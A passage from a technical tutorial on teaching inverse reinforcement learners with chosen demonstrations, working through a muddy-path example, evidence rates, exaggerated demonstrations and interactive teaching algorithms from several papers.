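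KL(w\* ‖ w) = Σ_ξ P(ξ | w\*) log [P(ξ | w\*) / P(ξ | w)]

Here the divergence is 0.212 × (−1.225) + 0.576 × 0.775 + 0.212 × 2.775 = 0.775 nats. Dividing 4.6 by 0.775 gives 5.9, so the learner needs about six sampled walks.

When a teacher chooses which route to demonstrate, each showing adds that route's log-likelihood ratio to the evidence for the target reward. Route C adds 2.775 nats, so one showing raises the target's probability to 0.94 and two raise it to 0.996. Route C is an exaggerated demonstration, meaning that it is suboptimal under the target reward but gives stronger evidence for that reward than the optimal route does.

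Six sampled walks are enough only on average. One walk in five follows route A and pushes the learner towards the wrong reward, and the gain from a single walk has a standard deviation of 1.30 nats, well above its mean. After six walks, the learner has reached 0.99 about 62% of the time. Raising that chance above 90% takes fourteen walks.

The number of demonstrations needed also depends on which reward is the target, because the divergence is not symmetric. If the target is w = 0 and the rival is w = 2, a sampled walk gives 0.641 nats of evidence on average and the best single route, A, gives 1.225, so the teacher needs four showings of A. Route A is weaker evidence for w = 0 than route C is for w = 2, because a walker who minds mud a little still takes A one time in five, while a walker who does not mind it almost never takes C.

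Choosing demonstrations also helps more when the learner assumes a noisier demonstrator. At β = ½, a walk sampled from an equally noisy walker gains 0.261 nats on average, while route C gains 1.261. The learner needs about eighteen sampled walks instead of six, but only four showings of C instead of two. In the trajectory form, when β is small, the gain from a chosen trajectory shrinks roughly in proportion to β, while the average gain from a sampled one shrinks roughly in proportion to β².

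### Rivals on both sides

When the target has several rivals, the one that takes longest to rule out determines how many demonstrations are needed. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) derives the long-run rate for a standard Bayesian learner with finitely many hypotheses and possible observations. If the observations are drawn from the target's distribution, the log-odds of the target against all its rivals combined, divided by the number of observations, converge to the smallest divergence KL(w\* ‖ w) over all rivals w. This holds with probability 1 for any prior that gives every hypothesis some weight.

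A teacher who chooses demonstrations can likewise aim to make the smallest gain over any rival as large as possible. When w = 4 is added to the muddy-path candidates, Route C, the fastest choice against w = 0, loses 1.225 nats against w = 4 each time the teacher shows it. Two showings of C gave the target a probability of 0.996 when w = 0 was the only rival, but now they give it 0.08 and w = 4 gets 0.92. Route A does well against w = 4 but poorly against w = 0.

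A set of walks with an average of m muddy cells gains 2.775 − 2m nats per walk over w = 0 and 2m − 1.225 over w = 4. The smaller gain is largest at m = 1, where both are 0.775. The teacher can reach this by showing B every time or by alternating between A and C, but cannot guarantee more, and 0.775 is exactly the average from sampling.

Choosing demonstrations instead of sampling them still removes chance from the result. With two rival rewards remaining, seven demonstrations of B always raise the target reward's probability to 0.99. Seven sampled walks do so only if they cross exactly seven muddy cells in total, which happens 23% of the time.

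The same trade-off holds for any trajectory-form learner with a linear reward in a deterministic world. Write φ̄ for the average feature counts of the demonstrations the teacher shows, and μ\* for the average that a noisy-rational demonstrator with the target reward would produce from the same start. The average gain over a rival w is then

KL(w\* ‖ w) + β (w\* − w) · (φ̄ − μ\*)

The first term comes from sampling, and the second from the teacher's choice of demonstrations. Suppose the target is a weighted average of its rivals, as 2 is the average of 0 and 4. Then the second term, averaged over the rivals with the same weights, is zero whatever the teacher shows, so a gain over one rival comes at the expense of another. If the target is at an edge of the candidates, so that no weighted average of the rivals equals it, some choice of φ̄ raises the gain over every rival at once, provided the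 available trajectories differ in the relevant features.

For example, with candidates 0, 2 and 4 and a target of w = 4, each showing of C gives 1.225 nats of evidence for the target over w = 2 and 4 nats over w = 0. Four showings are enough to bring the target's posterior probability to 0.99, whereas a target of w = 2 needed seven.

Choosing the demonstrations can help teach a middle target if one rival is harder to rule out than the other. Suppose the rival w = 4 is replaced with w = 3, which is harder to tell from w = 2. Sampled walks then favor w = 2 over w = 3 by only 0.207 nats on average, compared with 0.775 over w = 0. By showing A about one time in five and B otherwise, the teacher gives up some of the gain over w = 0 and brings both rates to 0.396, nearly doubling the guaranteed rate. In the earlier example, the two rivals were equally hard to rule out, so no such trade could raise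 the guaranteed rate.

### Why repetition counts as evidence

Nearly all the best sets so far consist of one route shown several times. Under the learner's noisy-rational model, a single showing of B might have been a slip. Each further showing makes a slip less plausible and raises the log-odds by another 0.775 nats.

A hard-rational learner gains nothing from seeing the same demonstration again, so it needs only enough demonstrations to cover the inequalities that matter. Brown and Niekum measured this number on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, using single state-action pairs as demonstrations. Their teacher gave about 17 pairs on average, and the policy from the maximum-likelihood reward then chose a wrong action in fewer than 1% of states. At finite β, a learner that saw each pair once would still be uncertain about the reward, and the teacher could reduce that uncertainty by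 showing the set again.

For a learner that uses the action form, evidence can also accumulate within a single trajectory, because a demonstrator who returns to a state and makes the same choice supplies the same evidence again. Suppose a walker steps onto an orange tile with probability 0.3 if orange is safe and 0.1 if it is dangerous, and steps back off with probability 0.25 if orange is safe and 0.4 if it is dangerous. Stepping on adds log 3 ≈ 1.10 nats of evidence for "safe", and stepping off removes 0.47. Each loop therefore adds 0.63 nats, and eight loops add 5.0, which is enough to raise the learner's probability of "safe" from 0.5 to above 0.99 in one demonstration.

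Looping works only if the return step loses less evidence about the reward than the outward step gains. Ho and colleagues' model predicts looping when the teacher's penalty for longer trajectories is small, and the human teachers they studied also looped.

A loop in a demonstration affects a trajectory-form learner only through the loop's feature counts. If the loop adds two dry steps to a walk home, and all candidate rewards assign the same penalty to a step, the likelihood ratios don't change and the learner learns nothing from the loop.

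### Hand-picked data treated as independent samples

These counts all rely on the learner treating hand-picked demonstrations as independent samples. Zhu points out that optimal teaching violates this independence assumption on purpose. A walker with w = 2 would take route B seven times in a row with a probability of only about 0.02. But the learner only compares the candidates with each other, and the same sequence has a probability of about 0.0001 under w = 0 or w = 4.

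Zhu gives an extreme example of this. To teach the mean of a bell curve with known variance, the teacher can give n identical numbers. Identical numbers are very unlikely under that variance, but the learner treats the variance as fixed, so this doesn't affect what it infers. A muddy-path learner that was also estimating β would be affected, because seven identical walks would lead it to infer that the demonstrator hardly ever slips.

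Repeated demonstrations count only because the standard reward learners assume sampling with replacement. Some of the learners that Simon and Telle study assume sampling without replacement, and these accept only collections without repeats.

A learner that knew about the teacher could learn faster than the rates above. Wang and colleagues study a teacher and learner who update a shared table of likelihoods after every round, alternately rescaling its rows and columns until both have the required sums. The teacher samples from the adjusted table, and the learner uses the same table to interpret the sample. For the muddy path with candidates 0, 2 and 4 and a target of w = 2, their formula gives a long-run rate of 1.04 nats per demonstration, about a third higher than 0.775, the highest rate any teacher can achieve with the literal learner.

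They also compared long-run rates on randomly generated likelihood tables. The cooperative pair was faster on average at every size they tried, and for square tables larger than 17 × 17 it was faster in all 100 million they drew. On 20 × 20 tables, it was already ahead after 5 rounds and was ahead after 30. Random tables may not resemble the ones that reward functions produce, and the speed depends on both sides adjusting, so a teacher facing a standard learner cannot count on it.

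### A size guarantee for noise-tolerant classification

The muddy path is small enough to work out by hand. For larger problems a teacher would like a general bound on the number of examples, and classification has one for learners that tolerate noise. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, wanted to train online workers to label images, such as butterflies and moths. They model a worker as holding one hypothesis at a time, drawn at first from a prior. The worker keeps it while the correct labels agree with it. After a contradiction, the worker draws a new hypothesis h with probability proportional to its prior multiplied by

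1 / (1 + exp(−α h(x) y))

for every example x, with correct label y = ±1, that h has labelled wrongly so far. The sign of h(x) is the hypothesis's label and its size is the confidence behind it. The parameter α plays a role like that of β: a hypothesis that is confidently wrong loses most of its weight, and as α grows without limit a single mistake eliminates it.

Log-odds add here as well. Each example that a rival labels incorrectly raises the target's log-odds against that rival by log(1 + exp(α|h(x)|)), which is more than 0.69 nats, and an example that the rival labels correctly leaves them unchanged. No example lowers the target's log-odds, because the target labels every example correctly. A demonstration, however, can favour a rival, as C favours w = 4.

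The teacher wants the smallest set of examples that brings the worker's expected error down to ε. Singla and colleagues prove that finding this set is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist, and they use a greedy method instead. At each step it adds the example that removes the most weight from wrong hypotheses, counting a hypothesis more heavily if it makes more mistakes. Let P₀ be the prior probability of the target hypothesis, and let OPT(e) be the smallest number of examples that achieves error e. The greedy teacher reaches error ε after at most

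OPT(P₀ε/2) × log(1/(P₀ε))

examples. The benchmark is the best set for a stricter goal than the teacher's own. With 100 equally likely hypotheses and ε = 0.05, the logarithm is 7.6, so the teacher uses at most 7.6 times as many examples as the best possible set for an error of 0.00025.

For hypotheses that separate the two classes with a line, plane or hyperplane, Singla and colleagues also bound the number of examples directly, at 8 log²(2/ε) for an error of ε. That is about 109 examples for an error of 5% and 225 for 1%, regardless of the number of hypotheses or features. The result requires at least 8 log²(2/ε) images in each group that no hypothesis splits between the two classes, so that the teacher can make the same point repeatedly with different examples.

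They tested the greedy teacher on Amazon's Mechanical Turk with α = 2, in three image-labelling tasks with 780, 300 and 520 workers. In all three, the workers it taught classified new images significantly better than untaught workers. It also beat a noise-free teacher, which assumes that one contradiction eliminates a hypothesis, at p = 0.05 on drawings of invented insects and p = 0.002 on woodpeckers. The results were closer against random examples, with p = 0.05 on the insects and p = 0.07 on the woodpeckers. The noise-free teacher began with hard examples, soon wrongly classed its workers as having adopted the target, and then picked examples at random.

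The guarantee does not carry over directly to reward learning. Its proof assumes that an example removes less weight from the wrong hypotheses when it is shown later, and that no example restores weight to them. With a noisy-rational learner, the second assumption fails whenever a demonstration is more probable under a wrong reward than under the target reward, because the demonstration then raises the wrong reward's weight relative to the target's.

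## Teaching a maximum-entropy learner by matching feature counts

A maximum-entropy learner keeps one estimate of the weights and does not track its uncertainty. Showing it the same set of demonstrations twice does not change the estimate, because the average feature counts stay the same, whereas repetition helps a Bayesian learner a great deal. So when the teacher chooses demonstrations for a maximum-entropy learner, it is in effect choosing their average feature counts.

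### The condition on the average

For demonstrations from one start state in a deterministic world, write φ̄ for the average of the feature counts shown and μ(w) for the average that a noisy-rational demonstrator with weights w would produce. The learner adjusts its weights until the two agree, because the log-likelihood per demonstration, L(w), has the gradient

∇L(w) = β [φ̄ − μ(w)]

The second derivative of L is −β² times the covariance of the feature counts, so L never curves upwards and has no false peaks. The learner therefore settles on the target weights only if

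φ̄ = μ(w\*)

The moment-matching condition requires the teacher's demonstrations to have the same average feature counts that a noisy-rational demonstrator with the target reward would produce, mistakes included. A teacher who shows only the best route leaves out these mistakes, so the learner fits a different reward.

Matching feature counts cannot distinguish the target from other rewards that produce the same behaviour, and no finite weights can match some averages. The model gives every trajectory a positive probability, so μ(w) lies strictly inside the range of averages that mixtures of trajectories can reach. If the teacher's average is on the edge of that range, the learner keeps raising its weights and never finds a match.

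### Teaching a mud penalty of 2.5

Suppose the target mud penalty on the muddy path is w = 2.5, with the step cost known and β = 1. Route B is best, with a reward of −7.5 against −8 for C and −9 for A. A noisy-rational walker with this penalty takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.122, 0.547 and 0.331, and so crosses 0.79 muddy cells on average. B crosses one muddy cell, so if the teacher shows only B, the demonstrated average is 1 however many times it is shown, and the learner settles on w = 2.

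The teacher has to mix in some Cs to bring the average down. The table gives the penalty the learner infers from several sets.

| Demonstrations | Average muddy cells | Penalty learned |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | 0 | grows without limit |
| One B, one C | 0.50 | 3.27 |
| Three Bs, one C | 0.75 | 2.60 |
| Four Bs, one C | 0.80 | 2.48 |
| Five Bs, one C | 0.83 | 2.40 |
| Any number of Bs | 1.00 | 2.00 |
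| Four Bs, one A | 1.20 | 1.52 |

Four Bs and one C bring the learner's estimate within 0.03 of the target, and a finer mix of fifteen Bs and four Cs brings it to 2.502. If the teacher instead sampled walks home as a noisy-rational walker with w = 2.5 would, the estimate after n walks would have a standard deviation of about 1.56/√n, and it would take about 4,500 walks to shrink that to the error left by the five chosen walks.

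The difference between a learned penalty of 2 and one of 2.48 can matter later. Suppose a walker must either cross three muddy cells or take a detour of seven extra steps. A walker with the true penalty takes the detour, because the mud would subtract 7.5 points and the detour only 7. A learner with a penalty of 2.48 also takes the detour, but a learner with a penalty of 2 crosses the mud and ends up half a point worse off.

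C alone teaches this learner very badly. C crosses no mud, but the learner expects a little mud under any finite penalty, so its estimate climbs for as long as it keeps fitting. A Bayesian learner choosing between w = 0 and w = 2 found C the most convincing route, because that learner could not choose any other value.

With a target of 1.5, the demonstration that departs from B has to be A. B is still the best route, but the noisy-rational average is now 1.21 muddy cells, so the teacher has to raise the average of the demonstrations instead of lowering it. A teacher who dislikes mud must therefore walk through two muddy cells on purpose, giving up half a point, to keep the learner from thinking mud is worse than it is. The deviation has to raise the average when the target is below 2 and lower it when the target is above 2, because B alone teaches a value of 2.

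The demonstrations have to change again if the learner must also infer the step cost. The learner then matches two averages, 5.87 steps and 0.79 muddy cells, and the only mixture of the three routes with both is the noisy-rational one, 12% A, 55% B and 33% C. Four Bs and one C now fail because they contain no A, and any finite weights give A some probability. Both weights grow without limit, and their ratio approaches 3. One A, five Bs and three Cs work much better, teaching a step cost of 1.06 and a mud penalty of 2.67, or 2.52 extra steps per muddy cell. Larger problems usually have many more trajectories than features, which leaves the teacher some choice. With d features, a mixture of at most d + 1 different trajectories can always produce the required average.

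### One demonstration in place of a mixture

Often the teacher has time for a single demonstration and cannot mix. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose choosing the trajectory that maximises

w\* · φ(ξ) − κ ‖μ(w\*) − φ(ξ)‖²

The first term is the reward the demonstrator earns while demonstrating. The second is the squared distance between this trajectory's feature counts and the noisy-rational average, weighted by κ. In their game the human's own reward counts during the demonstration, so the first term has the role that teaching effort had earlier. The distance is a proxy for the reward the robot will lose by acting on the wrong weights, which takes a lot of computation to calculate for every candidate trajectory.

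On the muddy path, with distance measured in muddy cells, the rule picks B for w = 2.5. This doesn't help, because a single walk crosses a whole number of muddy cells and so cannot match the average of 0.79. The rule departs from the best route when the target w is just above 3. At w = 3.1, C is the best route by 0.1, but the noisy-rational average is 0.56 muddy cells, which is closer to B's one than to C's zero, so the rule picks B for κ above about 0.85. The learner then infers w = 2, which is wrong but finite, whereas C would have sent its estimate to infinity.

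Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small game about making paperclips and staples to prove that optimal behaviour is not always the best demonstration. They then tested the rule on a grid where reward is a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on known points. In the first half of each episode, a simulated human drives the robot from the middle of the map. In the second half, the robot starts somewhere random and acts on its maximum-entropy estimate of the reward. They drew 500 sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features, and gave the learner an expert demonstration and an instructive one for each set. The expert maximises reward during the demonstration and ignores what the robot learns from it.

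They scored the robot on regret, on the KL divergence between the trajectory distributions under the inferred and true rewards, and on the distance between the two reward vectors. The instructive demonstration did better on all three (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 each time). Its advantage on the last two measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, which they take to mean that fewer weights are easier to teach. In their illustrated example, the expert heads for the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where the peak is. The instructive path visits both areas of high reward, as a noisy-rational agent would over many runs.

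The evidence comes from a simulated learner that behaves exactly as the rule assumes, and regret was lowest when that learner assumed an intermediate β. The rule also weights mismatches in all features equally, whether or not a feature affects the reward.

### Learners that update after every demonstration

So far the learner has collected all the demonstrations before fitting anything. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study one that takes a single gradient step per demonstration:

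w_{t+1} = w_t + η_t [φ(ξ_t) − μ(w_t)]

Here η_t is the learning rate, φ(ξ_t) is the vector of feature counts of the demonstration at step t, and μ(w_t) is the vector of counts the learner expects from the same starting state. If the new weights fall outside a large ball, the learner projects them back to its edge. The learner retains nothing from past demonstrations except its current weights, so the order in which the teacher shows them matters.

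Their omniscient teacher knows the learner's weights, learning rate and update rule. At each step it picks the start state and trajectory that will leave the learner closest to the target weights, which means minimising

η_t² ‖φ(ξ) − μ(w_t)‖² − 2η_t (w\* − w_t) · [φ(ξ) − μ(w_t)]

The second term rewards movement in the right direction and the first penalises moving too far.

Suppose the muddy-path learner starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 1. The target is 2.5, and the teacher can show any route. The learner expects 1.71 muddy cells, so showing C, which has none, moves w to 1.71. A second C moves it to 2.83, which overshoots the target but is closer than B would have brought it. The teacher then shows B. The learner now expects 0.66 muddy cells and sees one, so w drops to 2.49. The teacher should stop there, since any further route would move w away from the target. A learner that fitted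 the same three walks as a batch would reach 3.83, and the one-step learner would reach 2.90 if shown C, B, C.

The convergence guarantee requires that at every step the teacher can find a demonstration whose feature counts move the learner towards the target weights by at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, with an error no larger than a bound Δ. Kamalaruban and colleagues call such a teacher Δ-rich. The distance then shrinks by a constant factor each time, so getting within ε′ of the target weights takes a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε′). To guarantee reward as well, they also assume that the learner's reward changes smoothly with its weights, and that for some weights the learner's noisy policy earns within ε/2 of the optimal policy's reward. The learner's total reward then comes within ε of the optimum after a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε).

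These conditions are strict. The permitted Δ shrinks with the square of ε′, and ε′ shrinks with the square of ε, so halving the tolerated loss of reward reduces the permitted error in the demonstrations by a factor of about sixteen. The formula for ε′ also includes a factor of (1 − γ)⁵, which is 10⁻¹⁰ at a discount factor of 0.99.

The teacher is also limited to trajectories that its optimal policy would produce. It can choose the start and choose among equally good options, but it cannot include a deliberate mistake. On the muddy path, with one start and a target of 2.5, it can show only B, so the learner settles at 2 no matter what the teacher knows about the learner's gradients.

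The target itself is also a problem, because the weights that make this learner perform best need not be the weights that describe what the teacher wants. The learner acts on its noisy policy, and a walker who does that loses 0.35 points per walk with the true penalty of 2.5, but 0.33 with a penalty of about 3. No penalty does better while the step cost stays fixed, so the condition on the learner's policy fails for any ε below about 0.66.

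*Assisted Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Kamalaruban, Mittal and colleagues, analyses a teacher who picks demonstrations at random from the optimal policy. It proves that a number of demonstrations growing as 1/ε² is sufficient. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies this bound by a hundred but only adds a constant to the omniscient teacher's bound. The two bounds are only loosely comparable, because ε is a gap in the learner's loss function for the random teacher and a distance between weights for the omniscient teacher. Both are also upper bounds, so they don't show that random teaching must be that slow.

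Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues built a driving environment with 40 short lanes of eight types. Some had stones or grass, and others had pedestrians or a lane reserved for shared cars. The learner started with some knowledge of the first four types. Averaged over ten runs, the learner's weights reached the target fastest with the omniscient teacher.

They also tried a blackbox teacher, which does not know how the learner updates. It tests the learner at intervals and shows the demonstration whose true reward differs most from what the learner would earn from the same start. It still taught much faster than random choice. On the reserved-lane type, it reduced the loss of reward faster than the omniscient teacher because it immediately chose the tasks where the learner was losing most.

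The blackbox teacher failed when the learner could not represent the reward. In one variant the teacher prefers the reserved lane unless police are present, which no weighted sum of the features can express. Because the learner kept failing there, the teacher showed that lane over and over, and the learner did worse overall than under random teaching. Adding squared terms to the learner's reward fixed the problem.

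Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude from their result that if a well-informed teacher can steer a learner this quickly, a malicious teacher can also steer it quickly.

### Choosing by difficulty

The omniscient teacher needs the learner's update rule, which nobody has for a human student. In *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021) compare the teacher's and learner's policies instead. They define a demonstration's difficulty for an agent as one divided by the probability that the agent would take all the demonstrated actions. The teacher shows the demonstration with the largest ratio of the learner's difficulty to its own, which favors demonstrations that the teacher would be likely to produce and the learner would not.

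The logarithm of this ratio has already appeared, as the evidence a demonstration adds for the target over a rival. Here the learner's current estimate takes the rival's place. For a maximum-entropy learner in a deterministic world, Yengera and colleagues show that

(w\* − w_t) · [φ(ξ) − μ(w_t)] = log(learner's difficulty / teacher's difficulty) + K_t

where K_t is the same for every demonstration from a given start. So the highest ratio belongs to the demonstration that pulls the learner most strongly in the right direction. This is the omniscient rule without its penalty for moving too far, and for small learning rates that penalty hardly matters.

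The missing term matters close to the target. On the muddy path, the rule always picks an extreme route: C while the estimate is below 2.5 and A once it is above. At a learning rate of 1, it starts with two Cs, as the omniscient teacher does, but then picks A, which lowers the estimate from 2.83 to 1.49. At a learning rate of 0.1, it picks C about twenty times in a row, and the estimate then fluctuates within roughly 0.12 of the target. Halving that range requires halving the learning rate, which doubles the number of Cs, so the number of demonstrations grows as 1/ε, not as log(1/ε).

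Yengera and colleagues state a log(1/ε) guarantee for the rule, but their proof gives it little support. The proof assumes that the learner closes some fraction b of its remaining distance to the target at each step, subject to errors that accumulate to at least √(ηL)/b, where η is the largest learning rate and L bounds the size of the feature counts. Since b is at most ηL/z, where z is the learner's greatest distance from the target during teaching, and the proof assumes ηL ≤ 1, the accumulated error is at least z. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner ends up any closer to the target than it was at its farthest point.

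The evidence for the rule is therefore experimental. In a driving world with eight types of task and a non-linear reward, averaged over ten runs, it beat random choice and the fixed set of demonstrations that Brown and Niekum's method computes in advance. It also beat versions of itself that used only the teacher's or only the learner's difficulty. It matched the blackbox teacher without needing the true reward function, though it needs a policy to compare against.

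The rule even beat the omniscient teacher, which moves the learner towards one particular set of weights. With a non-linear reward, this is no longer the best way to improve the learner's driving, because the likelihood can have several peaks. The rule also returned to tasks that the learner had mastered and then begun to forget.

### Teaching with one glimpse of the learner per step

Both interactive methods assume that the teacher can estimate the learner's whole policy, if necessary by testing the learner repeatedly from every starting point. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023) allow the teacher only one trajectory from the learner per step. The teacher therefore has to do inverse reinforcement learning itself, inferring the learner's current reward from its behaviour before choosing what to show.

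At each step, the teacher picks the start state where, given its uncertainty about the learner, the learner's loss could be largest. The risk measure it uses is adapted from one that Brown and colleagues designed for robots requesting help. The teacher watches the learner do one run from that state and refits its estimate of the learner's weights with a hundred gradient steps. It then shows the learner the demonstration with the highest difficulty ratio.

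Standard methods need adapting because the student's policy changes. Older runs come from policies it no longer follows, so the teacher starts from its last estimate and refits it using only the newest run. It also gives older runs less weight when choosing the next test.

The table shows how many demonstrations each teacher needed, on average over 16 runs in the driving world, to bring the learner's loss of reward below a threshold.

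| Teacher | Loss 2 | Loss 1 | Loss 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Standard inference methods, unadapted | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Adapted inference, random test states | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Adapted inference, chosen test states | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Sees the learner's exact policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

A teacher who treats the student as fixed does worse than one who ignores the student. Choosing where to test the student saves many demonstrations at the early thresholds but few at the last, which takes 46 demonstrations instead of 49. Seeing the student's exact policy would save another 19.

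The student in these runs was a behavioural cloner, which scores the available actions directly and infers no reward. The table is therefore evidence that the difficulty rule tolerates a wrong model of the student, but it is weaker evidence about teaching a maximum-entropy learner. Zayanov and colleagues, whose paper also appeared in conference proceedings in 2024, warn that with short runs the teacher may infer too much from the latest few actions, and may have to reuse older runs at a lower weight or ask for more than one run per step. They give no convergence guarantee.

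### Learners with preferences of their own

If a learner only tries to imitate the demonstrations, the teacher just has to show it enough optimal behaviour. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *Learner-aware Teaching* that if the demonstrations match the optimal policy's feature counts to within ε, and the learner matches the demonstrations' feature counts to within ε, the learner's reward is at most 2ε below optimal (when the absolute values of the reward weights sum to at most 1). Showing optimal behaviour may not be enough when the learner cannot or will not copy it.

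Their example is a grid where stars are worth 1 and plus signs 0.9. The optimal policy goes to the nearest star and stays there. But the learner avoids green cells, and some of these are near the stars. Among the behaviours it accepts, it picks the one whose feature counts are closest to the demonstration's. As a simplified case, suppose it will spend at most a tenth of its time at the star. If it idles for the rest, its counts are 0.9 away from the demonstrated ones. If it collects plus signs instead, they are 1.27 away, because the demonstration contained none. So it idles and earns 0.1, when it could have earned 0.91. If the teacher had demonstrated collecting plus signs, the learner would have collected them.

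A teacher who knows the learner's limits can fix this by demonstrating the best policy within them. Tschiatschek and colleagues compared this approach with optimal demonstrations for five learners, each avoiding more cells than the last, on ten random grids per learner.

| Learner | Optimal demonstrations | Demonstrations fitted to the learner |
|---|---|---|
| No aversions | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Avoids cells nearest the stars | 0.01 | 7.20 |
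| Avoids more cells around the stars, and those at the plus signs | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Also avoids cells next to the plus signs | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Also avoids cells two away from the plus signs | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The collapse in the middle column is extreme partly by design, since the researchers placed the offending cells right beside the best objects.

A teacher that does not know the learner's limits can discover them by watching the learner. One method keeps a region of behaviour that the learner might accept and removes part of it each time the learner falls short. A second method takes the feature counts the learner achieved and aims the next demonstration slightly further toward higher reward. With a second set of learners, which treated their aversions as hard limits, the first method reached a reward of 7.50 after three rounds on a 10 × 10 grid, compared with 7.62 for a teacher that knew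 the limits and 3.94 for one that ignored them. Its reward then fell to 6.85 because small errors in computing the learner's closest acceptable behaviour led the teacher to remove too much of the region. The second method was slower, reaching 6.14 after three rounds, but it kept improving and finished at 7.64.

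## When the best demonstration is exaggerated

Some of the best demonstrations so far would be mistakes if the teacher were just doing the task. A walker with a mud penalty of 2 has no reason to take the eight-step detour C, yet C gave the strongest evidence for that penalty when the learner's only other candidate was no mud penalty. This exaggeration has two causes. The learner's prior may be biased away from the target, so the teacher has to exaggerate in the opposite direction. Or a rival reward may explain the optimal behaviour nearly as well as the target does, so the teacher needs behaviour that the rival explains badly. Extra demonstrations affect the two causes differently.

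### Making up for the learner's prior

Zhu works out the effect of the prior for a learner that is estimating the mean μ of a bell curve with known variance σ². The learner's prior for the mean is another bell curve, centred on μ₀ with variance σ₀². After n examples that add up to s, the learner's posterior is again a bell curve, and its centre is

(μ₀/σ₀² + s/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

The width of the posterior depends on n but not on the values shown. The teacher therefore gives the target μ\* the highest possible density by putting the centre exactly on it. Setting the expression equal to μ\*, solving for s and dividing by n gives the average that the examples should have:

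s/n = μ\* + (σ²/nσ₀²)(μ\* − μ₀)

Suppose the prior mean μ₀ is 0, the target is 1, and the prior variance σ₀² equals σ². A single example at 1 moves the learner only to 0.5, so the teacher should show 2 instead. Four examples should average 1.25, and a hundred should average 1.01. The total overshoot is one unit in each case, so the average overshoot shrinks as the number of examples grows. The prior acts like σ²/σ₀² imaginary examples at μ₀, which the teacher has to cancel only once. If σ₀² is a tenth of σ², the prior counts as ten such examples, and a single real example should be 11.

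The chosen examples are also exaggerated when the learner does not know the variance. In Zhu's three-dimensional version, the target mean is at the origin and the learner's prior mean is at (1, 1, 1). The algorithm picks four examples that form a tetrahedron, and their average is (−¼, −¼, −¼), on the far side of the target from the prior. Their teaching impedance is 1.69. Zhu also drew 100,000 random sets of four from the target distribution. Their average impedance was 9.06, and the best set had an impedance of 1.99.

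In the three-outcome problem described earlier, the best ten examples left out the first outcome, although its true probability is 0.1. The learner's prior is equivalent to having already seen the three outcomes 6, 3 and 1 times. A representative set of ten examples, in the true proportions (1, 3, 6), would bring these counts to 7, 6 and 7, so the learner's average estimate would be 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. The split that Zhu's algorithm chose (0, 2, 8) brings them to 6, 5 and 9, for an average estimate of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. This is still some way from the target of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, but the posterior density at the target is about six times higher than with the representative set. The representative set is hardly better than chance, with an impedance of 4.51 compared with an average of 4.97 for random sets of ten.

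With ten examples, the teacher cannot cancel this prior completely, because that would require showing the first outcome −4 times. With fifty, the teacher could make the learner's average estimate exactly right by showing the second outcome 15 times and the third 35 times, still without showing the first.

For a Bayesian reward learner that uses the trajectory form, a similar formula holds. Let its prior for the weights be a bell curve centred on w₀ with variance τ², and let the teacher give n demonstrations from one start in a deterministic world. The gradient of the log posterior is nβ[φ̄ − μ(w)] − (w − w₀)/τ², where μ(w) now means the noisy-rational average of the feature counts, as it did for the maximum-entropy learner. The target is the learner's most probable reward when this gradient is zero at w\*, which requires

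φ̄ = μ(w\*) + (w\* − w₀)/(nβτ²)

With a flat prior, the last term disappears, leaving the moment-matching condition from the previous section. Zhu's formula for the bell curve is another special case.

On the muddy path, suppose the target is w = 2, β is 1 and the learner's prior is centred on 0 with a variance of 2. A noisy-rational walker with w = 2 crosses one muddy cell per walk on average. The formula requires the lesson to contain one muddy cell fewer than this walker would cross on average in the same number of walks. The teacher should therefore show C for a lesson of one walk, three Bs and a C for four, and nine Bs and a C for ten. After each of these lessons, the learner's most probable penalty is 2. If the teacher shows only the optimal route B, the most probable penalty is 0.89 after one walk, 1.54 after four and 1.79 after ten.

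### Standing apart from a rival

Exaggeration can also help when the prior is even. Suppose the learner gives w = 0 and w = 2 probability one half each, and the target is w = 2. Showing the optimal route B once raises the probability of the target to 0.685, while showing the detour C raises it to 0.941. Showing route A lowers it to 0.227. Routes A and C earn the same reward under the target, −8 against −7 for B, but they err in opposite directions. Compared with taking the best route, taking C loses one unit of reward for a walker with w = 2 and four for a walker with w = 0, so the second walker is much less likely to take it.

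For a learner that uses the trajectory form, the evidence that a demonstration gives for the target over one rival w is

log [P(ξ | w\*) / P(ξ | w)] = β(w\* − w) · φ(ξ) − log [Z(w\*) / Z(w)]

The last term is the same for every trajectory from a given start. The most convincing trajectory therefore maximises (w\* − w) · φ(ξ), the target reward minus the rival reward, whereas someone doing the task maximises w\* · φ(ξ). Features with the same weight in both rewards drop out. On the muddy path, both rewards give a step the same penalty, so a route's length doesn't affect how convincing it is relative to the other routes. If C took 20 steps instead of 8, it would still be the most convincing route and would raise the probability of the target to 0.953, but the walker would give up 13 units of reward.

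A hard-rational learner should instead be shown only the optimal route, B. It takes B as proof that 1 ≤ w ≤ 3, which is enough to rule out w = 0. It takes C as proof that w ≥ 3, which rules out both the rival, w = 0, and the target, w = 2. If the learner was considering only those two values, it has no candidates left. If it was considering every possible penalty, it now believes the penalty is at least 3. Showing B afterwards doesn't correct the error, since only w = 3 fits both routes.

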